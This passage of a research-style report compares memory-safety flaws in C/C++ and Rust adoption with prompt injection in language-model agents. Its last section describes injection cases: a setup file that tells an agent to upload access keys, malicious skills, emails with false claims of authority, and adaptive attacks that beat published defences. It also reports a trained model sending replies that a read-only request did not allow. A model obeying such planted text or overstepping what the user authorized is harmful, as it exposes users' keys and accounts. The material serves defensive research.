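The true half-life could be longer than the estimate, because researchers can only measure the lifetimes of flaws that somebody has found, which leaves out those still undiscovered. The decay also depends on people searching for flaws, writing fixes and getting them installed, and it may speed up or slow down as the tools for finding flaws change.

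Prompt injection also may not have anything like a half-life. A programmer can remove an overflow by changing a particular line of code. When a language model follows a stranger's instruction in an email, there is usually no faulty line to correct, and training it to refuse one wording may leave others that work. A company that deploys only safer agents from now on would still have to replace its old ones, because they might not become safer with age.

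### Is the thousandfold reduction real?

The decline in Android also depends on the new code having few flaws. Vander Stoep estimated 0.2 memory safety vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust, since Google had found one potential vulnerability in roughly 5 million lines. The historical figure for Android's C and C++ was about 1,000 per million, a 5,000-fold difference that Vander Stoep rounded down to "more than 1000x".

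The one flaw, CVE-2025-48530, was an overflow in unsafe Rust code in CrabbyAVIF, a decoder for AVIF images. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it had a severity of 8.1 out of 10 and could have let an attacker run code remotely. Google fixed it before any public release and found that Android's hardened allocator would have made it unexploitable anyway.

An estimate based on one flaw is shaky, but it's possible to work out how shaky. If flaws turn up at random, a body of code that yields 5.6 of them on average would yield one or none only about 2.5% of the time. Using 5.6 as a pessimistic value instead of one gives a density of 1.1 flaws per million lines, and the density for C and C++ is still about 900 times higher.

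Developers also wrote little Rust for Android before 2023, so people have had much less time to look for flaws in it. If the average line was 18 months old, the average flaw lifetimes from Google's analysis imply that people would have found only 30% to 45% of the flaws. Correcting for this on top of the pessimistic count reduces the advantage to between 270 and 400 times, which is well below a thousand but still very large.

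The unsafe blocks, which make up 4% of the 5 million lines, or 200,000 lines, provide a separate check. If unsafe Rust had as many flaws per line as Android's C and C++, those lines would contain about 200 flaws. People should have found 60 to 90 of them at the same average age, but they found one.

This arithmetic cannot correct for differences in what the code does and who wrote it. Attackers and researchers spent years finding the flaws behind the C and C++ figure, in components of every kind, and they may have examined the Rust code less. Programmers also report flaws differently in the two languages, as Kobzol (2026) pointed out in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*. Maintainers of a Rust library treat it as faulty if safe code could misuse it in a way that corrupts memory, even when no real program does so. Almost any C library can be misused this way, but few people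 would report it, so the difference in reporting makes Rust look worse than it is.

A reduction of a hundredfold or more therefore looks solid. The thousandfold figure is plausible, but one flaw in young code can't establish it.

### Falling shares and falling counts

Android's best-known figures, like the 70% figures from Microsoft and Chromium, are shares of all vulnerabilities, so they can fall without anyone becoming safer. Google projected 36 memory safety vulnerabilities for 2024. If these were 24% of the total, there were about 150 vulnerabilities, including 114 of other kinds. If researchers had found twice as many of the other kinds, the memory safety share would have dropped to 14%, even though the number of memory safety vulnerabilities stayed the same.

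Android received an unusually large number of vulnerability reports in 2023. Memory safety vulnerabilities kept falling as a share of the total, but their number rose slightly. Google reported that the number also fell over the longer period, so Android's improvement up to 2024 was real. For 2025, Vander Stoep gave only the share, not the number.

The distinction between the share of memory flaws and their number matters more when totals vary as widely as they did in late 2026. *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported 25 fixes for October. *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported 216 for November, 23 of them critical. If memory flaws had made up 20% of each total, there would have been five in October and about 43 in November.

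Android still had memory corruption flaws in December. Google's notes for that month's release listed 85 fixed flaws. RodHat's *Android 17 QPR2* (2026) highlighted two: a video decoder that could write outside its memory bounds, and a timing error that corrupted memory in the component that handles calls over carriers' data networks. Either could let an attacker run code on a phone without its owner doing anything. Google had no reports of attackers using any of the 85.

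### What remains in 2026

The largest stock of memory-unsafe code is in software that nearly everyone depends on. The Linux kernel runs most servers and every Android phone. Wallen's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* reports that the kernel passed 43 million lines with that version, and most of those lines are in C. Android's version of Linux 6.12 was the first Android kernel to support Rust, and Google used it to ship its first production driver in Rust. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) describes how Linux, Windows, Android and the programming tool Git are all keeping their existing C and adding Rust around it.

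Researchers are still finding errors in old kernel code, even in code meant to keep other code safe. Linux lets users load small programs into the kernel after a component called the eBPF verifier has checked them. Faisal reported that Anthropic's researchers found more than 100 errors in that verifier while testing their methods on it.

Browser developers have started with the parts that attackers reach first. Chromium now uses Rust to parse PNG images, web fonts and JSON data, all of which can come from a hostile website. Much of the rest is still C++, including the large engines that lay out pages and run scripts. For the same reason, when Google made Android's Quick Share work with Apple's AirDrop, it used Rust for the code that reads data sent wirelessly from a stranger's device.

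Developers can completely replace smaller programs with memory-safe versions. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, switched its basic commands for copying, moving and deleting files to Rust in version 26.10. Botmonster Tech counted 44 security advisories for Ubuntu's Rust tools, and none of them concerned memory. We would expect this pattern if Rust removed one class of flaw and left others.

Developers can also deal with old C without waiting for its flaws to decay. Google has used AI to help rewrite giflib, a C library for GIF images, in Rust. Fil-C, a compiler that Sarnacki (2026) discussed in *Memory Safety Absolutists*, keeps the C or C++ source but changes how the program runs. It tracks which memory each pointer may use, adds a garbage collector, and stops the program at an invalid access. This gives existing programs the protection Java has, but also the garbage collector overhead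 that led kernel and firmware developers to avoid Java.

Mathematical proof can also remove the flaw from a C library without changing the language. A proof covers only the properties somebody has stated, so these must include memory safety. Such proofs used to take experts years of work, and few projects attempted them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

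Embedded systems, the small computers inside cars, appliances and industrial equipment, are likely to be the last to change. CSET noted that C and C++ produce compact programs and have mature compilers for nearly every processor, which matters a lot on cheap hardware. Firmware often runs with high privileges and without many of the mitigations that protect a phone or a laptop. Google has used Rust in firmware for years, but a manufacturer that does the same helps only its new devices unless it also updates the old ones. Devices that no longer get updates keep all their flaws, including those that researchers have since published.

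## What economic forces delayed the move to memory-safe languages and then sped it up?

For decades, a software company that switched to a memory-safe language had to accept slower programs, replace working code and retrain its staff. It got only part of the benefit, because its customers suffered most of the losses from memory corruption. The move sped up after Rust greatly reduced the drawbacks of switching, starting at a few companies that had to deal with attacks on software they wrote.

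### How much slowdown vendors accepted

Szekeres and colleagues examined in 2013 why vendors had adopted some defenses for C and C++ and ignored stronger ones. They concluded that techniques that slowed programs by more than roughly 10% tended not to come into wide use. Some experts put the limit at 5%, a view that also matched the rules of Microsoft's BlueHat Prize, a contest for new defenses. Their comparison included these figures:

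| Defense for C and C++ | Average slowdown | Largest slowdown | Widely used in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable memory | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Stack canaries | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| Address randomization, libraries only | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Address randomization, whole program (32-bit) | 10% | 26% | No |
| Write integrity testing | 10% | 25% | No |
| Control-flow integrity | 16% | 45% | No |
| Bounds checks on every pointer (SoftBound) | 67% | 150% | No |
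| Full memory safety (SoftBound with CETS) | 116% | 300% | No |

At a 116% slowdown, a company that kept 100 servers busy would need 216 for the same work. Small differences between rows mean little because most of the figures came from the tools' own developers, who used different computers and test programs.

Address randomization gives the best evidence that slowdown affected which defenses were adopted, because the table has two versions of it that slow programs by different amounts. Most Linux distributions randomized the addresses of libraries, which hardly slowed programs. They left the main program at a fixed address, where attackers could find code to reuse, because randomizing its address would have slowed 32-bit machines by 10% on average.

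The figures for these tools indicate how little slowdown vendors would tolerate. They don't measure how much slower an operating system in Java would have been, because the tools added checks to existing C programs. Hoare's customers in the 1960s tolerated more slowdown, but they were running their own programs and suffered from the errors themselves. A company selling an operating system had to weigh its product's speed against losses that mostly fell on other people.

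### Compatibility with existing code

Szekeres and colleagues blamed compatibility problems rather than speed for the failure of two defenses in the table, write integrity testing and control-flow integrity. They considered the slowdown from both fairly small.

A simple way to check bounds, for example, is to store the start and end of an object next to every pointer to it, so each pointer takes up three numbers instead of one. If the program passes a structure containing such pointers to an older library, the library reads the next item from the wrong place. A tool can keep the bounds somewhere else, but then an older library may change a pointer without updating its bounds, and the next check wrongly stops the program. Write integrity testing had to analyze a whole program at once to work out which objects each pointer might reach, but operating systems load and update shared libraries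 separately.

A new language faces the same difficulty on a larger scale. According to CSET, engineers still chose C and C++ in 2023 partly because those languages had many mature libraries. A programmer who needs to read a common file format can usually find a well-maintained C library for it. Companies also seldom build completely new systems, and even those have to work with old components.

### The price of rewriting, and the people to do it

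Rewriting an old program removes the compatibility problem, but rewrites have a bad reputation. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes a typical rewrite that is estimated to take nine months. After nine months, the team still has six months of work left because colleagues have been adding features to the old version, and they add more while the team copies those.

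This is a geometric series. Let *T* be the original estimate, and suppose each month of work on the old version creates *r* months of extra work for the people rewriting it. The total is then

*T* + *rT* + *r*²*T* + … = *T*/(1 − *r*).

In the example, nine months of rewriting leave six months of work, so *r* is 2/3 and the total is 27 months. If the company bans new features after 15 months, the team has four months of work left and finishes in month 19. The Pragmatic Engineer gives similar figures of about 18 months with a ban on new features and more than two years without one. So a company could either finish the rewrite late or stop adding features for a time.

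Jarred Sumner faced this choice with Bun, a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. Bun consisted mainly of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimated that a rewrite by hand would take three engineers about a year, with no new features, bug fixes or security fixes in the meantime. Sumner would never have agreed to that, so the realistic alternative was to keep fixing memory bugs one at a time.

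Google's experience with Android suggests that many companies overestimated the cost of switching, since using memory-safe languages only for new code was enough to reduce memory-safety flaws. But this approach works only if code in the new language can be combined with code in the old one.

A lack of skills was a smaller obstacle, or at least one with less evidence. CSET doubted there were enough experts to repair the existing C and C++ code. Government agencies advise companies switching languages to consider their staff's abilities and plan training, according to Industrial Cyber's *Global security agencies push for memory safe roadmaps to address software vulnerabilities*. At Google, the time reviewers spent on Rust code fell markedly between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep suspected that growing experience was the reason. If so, teams new to Rust can expect a slower start.

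### Who paid for the flaws

*It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety*, a paper by twenty-one specialists, calls the slow adoption of memory safety a market failure. Vendors pay for safer code, but customers and the public pay for most of the break-ins, outages and recovery work that unsafe code causes.

Suppose a vendor could spend $10 million on safer code and prevent $50 million in expected losses. Society would benefit, but if only 5% of the losses fell on the vendor, it would be spending $10 million to save itself $2.5 million. Its engineers would also have less time to build features that customers had asked for, and the specialists considered this lost opportunity more important than the direct expense.

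Customers could give vendors a reason to make safer products by paying more for them, but they usually can't tell which products are safer and have no reason to trust a vendor's claims. The specialists therefore wanted a common standard for memory safety that did not favor any technology. A government could then require "strong memory safety" in a contract, and a supplier could meet the requirement by using Rust, or by running C on a processor with built-in memory protection.

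Weak liability law made the problem worse. A vendor who knowingly kept using an unsafe language seldom had to compensate anyone for the resulting harm, and could truthfully say that the rest of the industry used unsafe languages too.

The specialists did not analyze this market failure in detail or measure how the losses were divided. Their explanation is plausible, but it can't be the only one, because before Rust, even a vendor that paid for every loss would have had few practical alternatives to C for writing an operating system kernel.

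### What Rust and the platform owners changed

Rust reduced how much speed and compatibility developers had to give up for memory safety. It needs no garbage collector, and it can call C functions and be called from C, so a team can replace one component and keep the rest.

Bun illustrates both advantages. The Rust rewrite kept the C++ that made up about a fifth of Bun's code, along with the large C and C++ libraries Bun depended on, including the JavaScript engine from Apple's Safari browser. On Linux and macOS, the Zig version had left out bounds checks to gain speed. The Rust version included them and still ran 2% to 5% faster in Sumner's tests on Linux. Much of the gain probably came from a feature that lets the compiler optimize Rust and C++ code together, so the tests don't prove that bounds checks don't slow programs down. But vendors had rejected defenses that slowed programs by 10%,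 and the safer version of Bun had no overall slowdown.

The companies that moved early, Google, Microsoft and Apple, were unusual in that each owns a platform, such as an operating system or a browser. They write much of its code, send out its updates and take the blame when attackers break in. Vander Stoep described how Google had kept unsafe code tolerable through automated analysis, run-time mitigations, sandboxes and constant patching, all of which took up computing power or developers' time. In the example above, such a company bears much more than 5% of the losses. It can also decide which language its engineers use for new code.

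A company that makes cheap connected devices is in nearly the opposite position. It sells each device once, often buys much of the software from other companies, and may never hear about an attack on a customer.

### Google's productivity figures

Google switched for security, but Vander Stoep was most surprised by how much more smoothly development went. In 2025, Google's developers had to undo medium and large Rust changes to Android about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes. Rust changes also spent about 25% less time in code review and needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size.

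Fewer rollbacks save much more than the time it takes to undo a change. After a rollback, the team has to redo and review the work, other teams may have to wait, and Google may hold an inquiry that leads to more rules.

To make the comparison fair, Google grouped changes by size, counted only its own Android platform developers, many of whom worked in both languages, and checked whether the differences lasted from year to year. A Rust change does slightly more than a C++ change with the same number of lines, so the comparison, if anything, makes Rust look worse than it is.

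But Google didn't randomly assign work to Rust or C++. Developers may have used Rust for new, self-contained components and C++ for changes to old code that many other components depend on, which would be riskier in any language. Developers who chose to learn Rust may also have been more careful than average. And Google's charts showed no units, so the rollback rate could have fallen from 8% to 2% or from 0.8% to 0.2%, and the first drop would prevent ten times as many rollbacks.

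The figures are good evidence that Rust did not slow Google down, which matters most to a company worried about the cost of switching. They are weaker evidence that another company would get a fourfold improvement.

### Government advice and the first legal duties

The US government has mostly given advice. In November 2022, the National Security Agency (NSA) recommended that organizations move to memory-safe languages. In December 2023, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced a joint guide with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guide urged manufacturers to publish "memory safe roadmaps" that would give dates for each phase, including when new systems would use safe languages, and cover training and outside suppliers. The White House published a report in favor of memory safety two months later.

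In October 2024, CISA and the FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2024) set a deadline for manufacturers whose software supports critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. If they had existing products written in memory-unsafe languages, failing to publish a memory-safety roadmap by January 1, 2026 would be considered dangerous. The guidance also called it dangerous to start a new product line in C or C++ when a safe alternative was readily available.

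For existing products, the agencies wanted a plan by 2026, not a replacement. They exempted products whose support would end before 2030, and they stated that the guidance was voluntary. TechRepublic's headline, *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026*, made the guidance sound more drastic than it was.

CISA and the FBI softened *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025) after receiving 78 public comments. They removed the date from the warning about missing roadmaps and included the deadline, now "the end of 2025", only as a recommended action. In a new note, they acknowledged that switching takes a lot of time and money, and suggested that companies could write new components in safe languages while using mitigations to protect the old ones. In June 2025, CISA (2025) announced another joint guide on the obstacles to adopting safe languages and ways around them.

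The deadline seems to have had little effect. According to notes by the developer tamnd (2026), about 300 companies had signed CISA's broader pledge to build safer products by May 2026, and Cloudflare, Fortinet and BeyondTrust had published progress reports that mentioned memory safety roadmaps. But CISA had not published a list of who had met the deadline, and it did not check whether companies kept their promises. These are one person's notes, but more established reporting also suggests that progress was slow. Zorz (2026) judged in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* that too many vendors had moved too slowly after years of urging. The CISA review, published in August, still listed memory safety errors among the avoidable errors that attackers exploit most, and blamed companies' culture more than any technical difficulty.

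CISA also had fewer people to keep up the pressure. In October, Geller (2026) described the agency in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* as still recovering from major workforce cuts. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* that two leaders of its campaign for safer products, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, had left and were starting their own organization to continue the work.

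The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, in contrast, is law. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers of connected products sold in the EU to report actively exploited flaws from September 2026 and to meet its security requirements for design and maintenance from December 2027. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't require any particular language, and tamnd's *Use-After-Free Landscape* calls the resulting pressure toward memory-safe languages "implicit". A manufacturer can keep using C if it meets the requirements, but it has to handle flaws at its own expense throughout the product's support period, which moves some of the cost of those flaws from users to the manufacturer.

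### AI makes translation cheaper

DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up a program called TRACTOR in 2024 to automate the translation of C into Rust. One of the best-documented large translations since then was of Bun, a program written in Zig that Anthropic had bought in December 2025. In May 2026, Sumner used an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to translate all of Bun into Rust in 11 days.

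Sumner began with a guide to expressing Zig patterns in Rust. Claude then worked out how long each piece of stored data had to stay in memory, because Rust's compiler requires this information and Zig's does not. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude translated all 1,448 files. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust and at least two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. Other copies then fixed compiler errors and test failures until the whole test suite passed.

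The reviewers caught errors that the compiler could not. In one case, the new code handed a block of memory to a C library that would finish using it later. Rust freed the block as soon as the current step ended, so the library would have used freed memory and then freed it again. The code still compiled because Rust's compiler does not check what a C library does with memory.

Sumner put the price at about $165,000, or 31 cents per line. Three engineers for a year might have cost four or five times as much. The saving in time was much larger, about 33-fold, and mattered more. An 11-day rewrite leaves little time to add features to the old version, so the series that turns nine months into 27 never builds up.

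After merging the code, the team fixed all 19 new faults it knew the translation had caused and carried out 11 rounds of AI security review. About 4% of the Rust code was in unsafe blocks, much of it to communicate with C and C++. In mid-June, about six weeks after the translation began, Anthropic started shipping the Rust version of Bun in its coding tool, Claude Code. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code and concluded that the Rust version was running on millions of devices.

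Sumner works for the company that sells the model. Bun was also an unusually good candidate for translation, because its tests made more than a million checks and were in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on both versions. At 31 cents per line, translating a billion lines of old code would cost about $310 million, which governments or large companies could afford. But much of that code has no comparable tests, and some of it controls hardware that a team would need to have. For such programs, the main expense is now likely to be checking the translation.

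### AI makes old flaws cheaper to find

AI has also increased the work of maintaining C code. In a discussion on LWN's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), the Linux developer Willy Tarreau said the kernel's security mailing list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. That rose to around ten a week, with worthless AI-written reports making up the increase. By March 2026 the list was getting five to ten reports a day, most of them correct, and had to bring in more maintainers. For the first time, different people were also reporting the same bug, and this was happening daily.

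More bug reports could either speed up or slow the move away from C. They mean more work for anyone who maintains C code, which makes switching more attractive. But Tarreau suspected that people were now finding bugs faster than developers were writing them, in which case old code is getting safer. If AI doubled the rate at which people find and fix flaws, the half-life estimated from Google's figures would fall from 1.7–2.8 years to about 10–17 months. A company could then keep its old C code with less risk.

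This helps only if someone fixes the flaws before attackers exploit them. Another participant in the LWN discussion expected trouble for users of small projects written in unsafe languages, because those projects' developers may never run the new tools.

The US government has responded mainly by trying to organize the repairs. In July it launched a clearinghouse for sharing and patching flaws found by AI (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). In September CISA stopped publishing its weekly vulnerability lists and turned to helping companies decide which flaws to fix first (Geller, 2026, *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*). Neither measure does much to remove the cause of the flaws.

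### Which forces fit the timing

The arrival of Rust best explains the timing of the move. For decades, languages with garbage collectors were little used in kernels and browser engines, and developers of those programs began to adopt memory-safe languages only after Rust's first stable release in 2015. Rust can't be the whole explanation, though, because much of Android's new memory-safe code was in Java and Kotlin, and Java had been available all along.

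Platform owners' own losses from memory corruption explain who moved first better than they explain when. Microsoft called for a safer systems language in 2019, around the time Google began to favor safe languages for new Android code, but both companies had suffered these losses for many years by then. The losses led to a change of language only once there was a usable alternative and, probably, growing frustration with mitigations.

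Higher productivity came too late to start the move, but it may help explain why Rust's use kept growing. Google's productivity comparisons go back only to 2023, when Rust was becoming common in Android. Users bore losses throughout, so those losses can't explain a change, but they help explain why makers of cheap devices have lagged behind.

The evidence that government pressure sped up the move is weaker. The NSA's advice came about three years after Google and Microsoft had turned toward memory-safe languages, and the 2026 deadline had little visible effect. The Cyber Resilience Act may do more, but its main requirements don't take effect for another year.

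AI has contributed the least of these forces so far, because large translations like Bun's date only from 2026, but it could matter most from now on. In early 2025, the twenty-one specialists did not expect nearly all new non-critical products to be memory-safe until after 2037. That was before anyone had translated half a million lines in 11 days, so their date now looks too late for well-tested, maintained software. It may still be about right for the firmware in a car or a factory.

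## Can a language model be made to separate instructions from data?

Developers can make a language model much less likely to obey planted text, either by training it or by changing how it represents text from outside. So far, attackers who adapt to these defenses still get through. A more basic problem is that often nobody can tell from the text alone what the model should ignore. This is probably the strongest objection to comparing prompt injection with memory corruption.

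### The same sentence can be a command or an attack

A tool can check whether every memory access in one run of a program stays within a live object, without knowing what the programmer wanted or who supplied the input. Fil-C, for example, stops a C program at an invalid access whether an attacker or a mistake caused it.

Prompt injection has no such test. Suppose a developer downloads a software package and asks a coding agent to follow the setup steps in its text file. The steps are to install two libraries, create a settings file, and upload the machine's access keys to a "license server". A stranger wrote all three commands. The developer wants the first two carried out, and the third is probably an attack. But some genuine products do contact a license server during setup, so the agent would need to know something about this product to be sure. And if the developer had only asked for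 a summary of the file, the agent would have been wrong to carry out any of the steps.

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter example: "Send the completed report to the address below." This is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but only something to mention if the user asked for a summary.

Agents routinely follow downloaded instructions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, and similar agents that people extend with "skills". A skill is mainly a written description of how to reach some goal, and by May 2026 marketplaces offered more than a million of them. An agent has to follow instructions in downloaded text to use skills, which exposes it to malicious ones. The scanning service VirusTotal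 had documented hundreds of malicious skills by February.

An attack may not contain an instruction. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, describe an email that requests a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The agent's decision depends on whether that claim is true. To test whether software could spot such claims, they generated 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in a single clause. In one version, the sender claimed the assistant already had authority to act, for instance under company policy. The other version made no such claim, and might just say an automatic reply would be fine. Two of Meta's injection detectors, given only the emails, scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The test was hard for these detectors because they look for phrases like "ignore all instructions". However,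 even a much better detector could not determine from an email what its recipient had authorized.

### Why the NCSC calls a model "inherently confusable"

David C reached a similar conclusion for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, based on how models work. Parameterized queries work because a database handles commands and values differently. A language model only predicts the next token, so developers who highlight the data or train the model to prioritize instructions are adding a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have.

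David C therefore suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make the confusion rarer and limit what the model can do when it is confused. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be a poor choice for it.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* adds that SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell a command from a value. English has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

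Predicting the next token doesn't prevent a model from using labels that record who wrote each earlier token. Bytes in a computer's memory had no inherent type either, until chipmakers added a permission bit for each page. The more serious problem is that a model has to learn from examples what the labels mean, and may learn this imperfectly, whereas a processor's circuits enforce the permission bit on every instruction.

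### Could a context window hold non-executable text?

Several researchers have proposed a language-model counterpart to non-executable memory. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists "non-executable data blocks" as a research direction and warns that the labels on these blocks have to change what the model does.

The hardware version did not end memory corruption, because attackers turned to reusing code that was already in the program. The version for language models has an additional problem, because untrusted text feeds directly into the calculation of the next token. A processor, by contrast, can leave a page of data untouched until an instruction reads it, and that instruction determines what happens to the data. Pant and colleagues point out that a model whose attention gave no weight to outside text would be useless, since it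 could not, for example, summarize an email. A "non-executable" mark can therefore only try to change how the text influences the model, so that the model reports an instruction instead of following it.

If the software marks the whole setup file as non-executable and the mark works, the agent will describe the setup instead of doing it. Without the mark, the third step is as executable as the other two. Marking only the third step would work, but somebody would have to find the attack first.

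### Marking text and training models to respect the marks

The easiest method to use is spotlighting, which marks untrusted text inside the prompt, such as by inserting a special character between its words. It requires no access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model can use it. But the marks are ordinary text, and the usual objection is that attackers can include them too (quoted in Willison, 2025).

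A developer who controls the model can train it on an instruction hierarchy. The training examples contain conflicts between sources, such as a system's instructions and a web page, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranked source. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) reports improvements of 10% to 63% over models without this training, depending on the test, with a best success rate of about 95%. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent 20 emails to a model that resists 95% of attacks would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once. Red Hat objects that the company training the model decides how to rank sources, although the people building the application know better which of their sources deserve trust.

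According to *ResumeShield* (2026), StruQ reserves certain delimiter tokens for the system's designer and fine-tunes the model to follow instructions only from the designer's part of the prompt. If an outsider types a delimiter's name, the text becomes ordinary tokens instead of the reserved one. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of responses, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the planted instruction, to make the first more likely relative to the second.

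*Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) compared versions of these methods on one open model, Qwen3.5-9B. The AlpacaFarm test used four fixed attacks and counted an attack as successful if the reply began with the attacker's chosen text. The TensorTrust test used attacks that people wrote to get past a model guarding access with a secret code. The last column shows how often the model still answered an extra question from a trusted source.

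| Defense | AlpacaFarm attacks that succeeded | TensorTrust attacks that succeeded | Trusted extra questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 35.3% | 92.5% |
| Spotlighting | 84.1% | 34.5% | 93.6% |
| Fine-tuning with reserved tokens | 0.0% | 7.7% | 68.4% |
| SecAlign's preference training | 0.0% | 26.2% | 14.7% |
| Semantic Overlays | 0.5% | 6.4% | 93.1% |

Spotlighting made little difference here. Fine-tuning and preference training stopped all the fixed attacks, but they also made the model ignore extra questions from the user. With preference training, the model seems to have learned to ignore any second request, whoever made it.

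Penman developed the defense in the last row and retrained the others on the same data, so the middle rows are not the original developers' models. Penman did test one of the original models, Meta-SecAlign, which uses a different base model. It did much better on the trusted questions, answering 78.7%, but 43.2% of the TensorTrust attacks succeeded, compared with 68.9% for the base model with no defense.

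Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that SecAlign training, which is meant to make a model less responsive to outside text, had made a larger model with 70 billion parameters more responsive. They gave the model their work emails and a user's request that authorized only reading, such as summarizing. The ordinary Llama model sent an unauthorized reply to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of those that didn't, while the SecAlign version replied to 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claims made little difference, so the test mostly measured overstepping, and an unwanted acknowledgment is a minor harm. The SecAlign version was also worse at reporting attacks. The researchers gave both models about 4,300 injections written by people and told them to flag anything suspicious. Neither model obeyed the injections, but the ordinary one flagged 89.8% of them and the SecAlign version only 54.6%.

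### Giving data its own representation

Other methods attach the label to the model's internal numbers, so an attacker can't forge it by writing text in an email. An early one, Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE), adds a learned list of numbers to each token's embedding to indicate its role. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embedding instead. It splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). It does this to every token from a data source, such as an uploaded file, and leaves instruction tokens unchanged. The word "send" therefore has one embedding in the user's request and a different one in a stranger's email. The developers then fine-tune the model on ordinary tasks, without any examples of attacks.

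Zverev and colleagues tested ASIDE on six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. On average, it reduced the success rate of indirect injections from 14.7% to 4.9% in one test and from 45% to 36% in another. ISE hardly helped in these tests, although Red Hat credits it with an improvement of 15% to 18%.

A model can represent the difference between instructions and data internally, but this doesn't always stop it from following instructions planted in the data. In the ASIDE version of Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could identify whether a token was instruction or data from the model's internal state, with 100% accuracy from the first layer. Yet in one test, planted instructions still succeeded in 41.3% of cases, compared with 43.3% for the ordinary version. In another test, ASIDE reduced successful attacks from 13.6% to 4.1%.

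The label may partly fade as the model processes the text, so *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) adds it at every layer instead of only at the input. Penman's Semantic Overlays work similarly but leave the original model unchanged, using small trained add-ons to adjust its internal state at each marked token in every layer except the first. Penman trained the add-ons on passages with planted instructions, and the target output was what the original model wrote when the planted instruction was absent. The model can still read the marked text, and it could quote all 500 test passages back exactly.

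Penman presents this as a language-model version of the NX bit, which hardware uses to mark memory as non-executable. The defense worked about as well as that comparison suggests against fixed attacks, but much worse against attacks designed to beat it. When a second AI model rewrote the planted instructions to get past the defense, they succeeded in 10.8% of cases, compared with 97% on the undefended model. An attacker who used the model's weights to search for effective strings of tokens succeeded on 72% of 50 AlpacaFarm items, compared with 0.5% for the fixed attacks on that benchmark.

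Further training against such attacks reduced their success rate from 72% to 14%, or seven successes out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 27%. Companies that keep their weights secret are less exposed to this kind of search. But the attacks show that the comparison with hardware fails in one respect, because the model's response to the mark depends partly on the attacker's words even though the attacker can't remove the mark.

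The same has happened to other defenses. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve recent defenses, including spotlighting. Fixed attacks fooled one email assistant less than 1% of the time. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian attacked it with an automated loop that kept revising the claims about who was asking and why the request was legitimate, and they succeeded in 96.7% of cases.

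### Defining security by source

One reply to the problem of definition is that software can record where text came from even when it can't determine what the text means. Perhaps users and developers could declare what each source is allowed to control. Memory safety also relies on declarations, since a buffer needs a declared length before anything can overflow it.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) builds a test on this idea. In one case, a user asks an agent to settle a complaint about a damaged item and names the platform's order record as the basis for the refund. The buyer submits evidence for a refund of $1,074.99, but the record authorizes $899.99. The attack has worked if the agent pays the larger sum, which can be judged without guessing what the user intended. The test only includes cases in which the user's request either determines the right answer or names the source that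 does. Requests often do neither, including the developer's request for the setup steps.

In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) try to cover agents more generally. They require that an agent pursue authorized objectives, that each action serve those objectives, that commands come from authenticated sources, and that information not cross privilege boundaries. Functions they call oracles check for violations of these properties. The definitions are precise, but they leave the difficult question to the oracles, which would have to judge, for example, whether uploading access keys serves the objective of installing a package.

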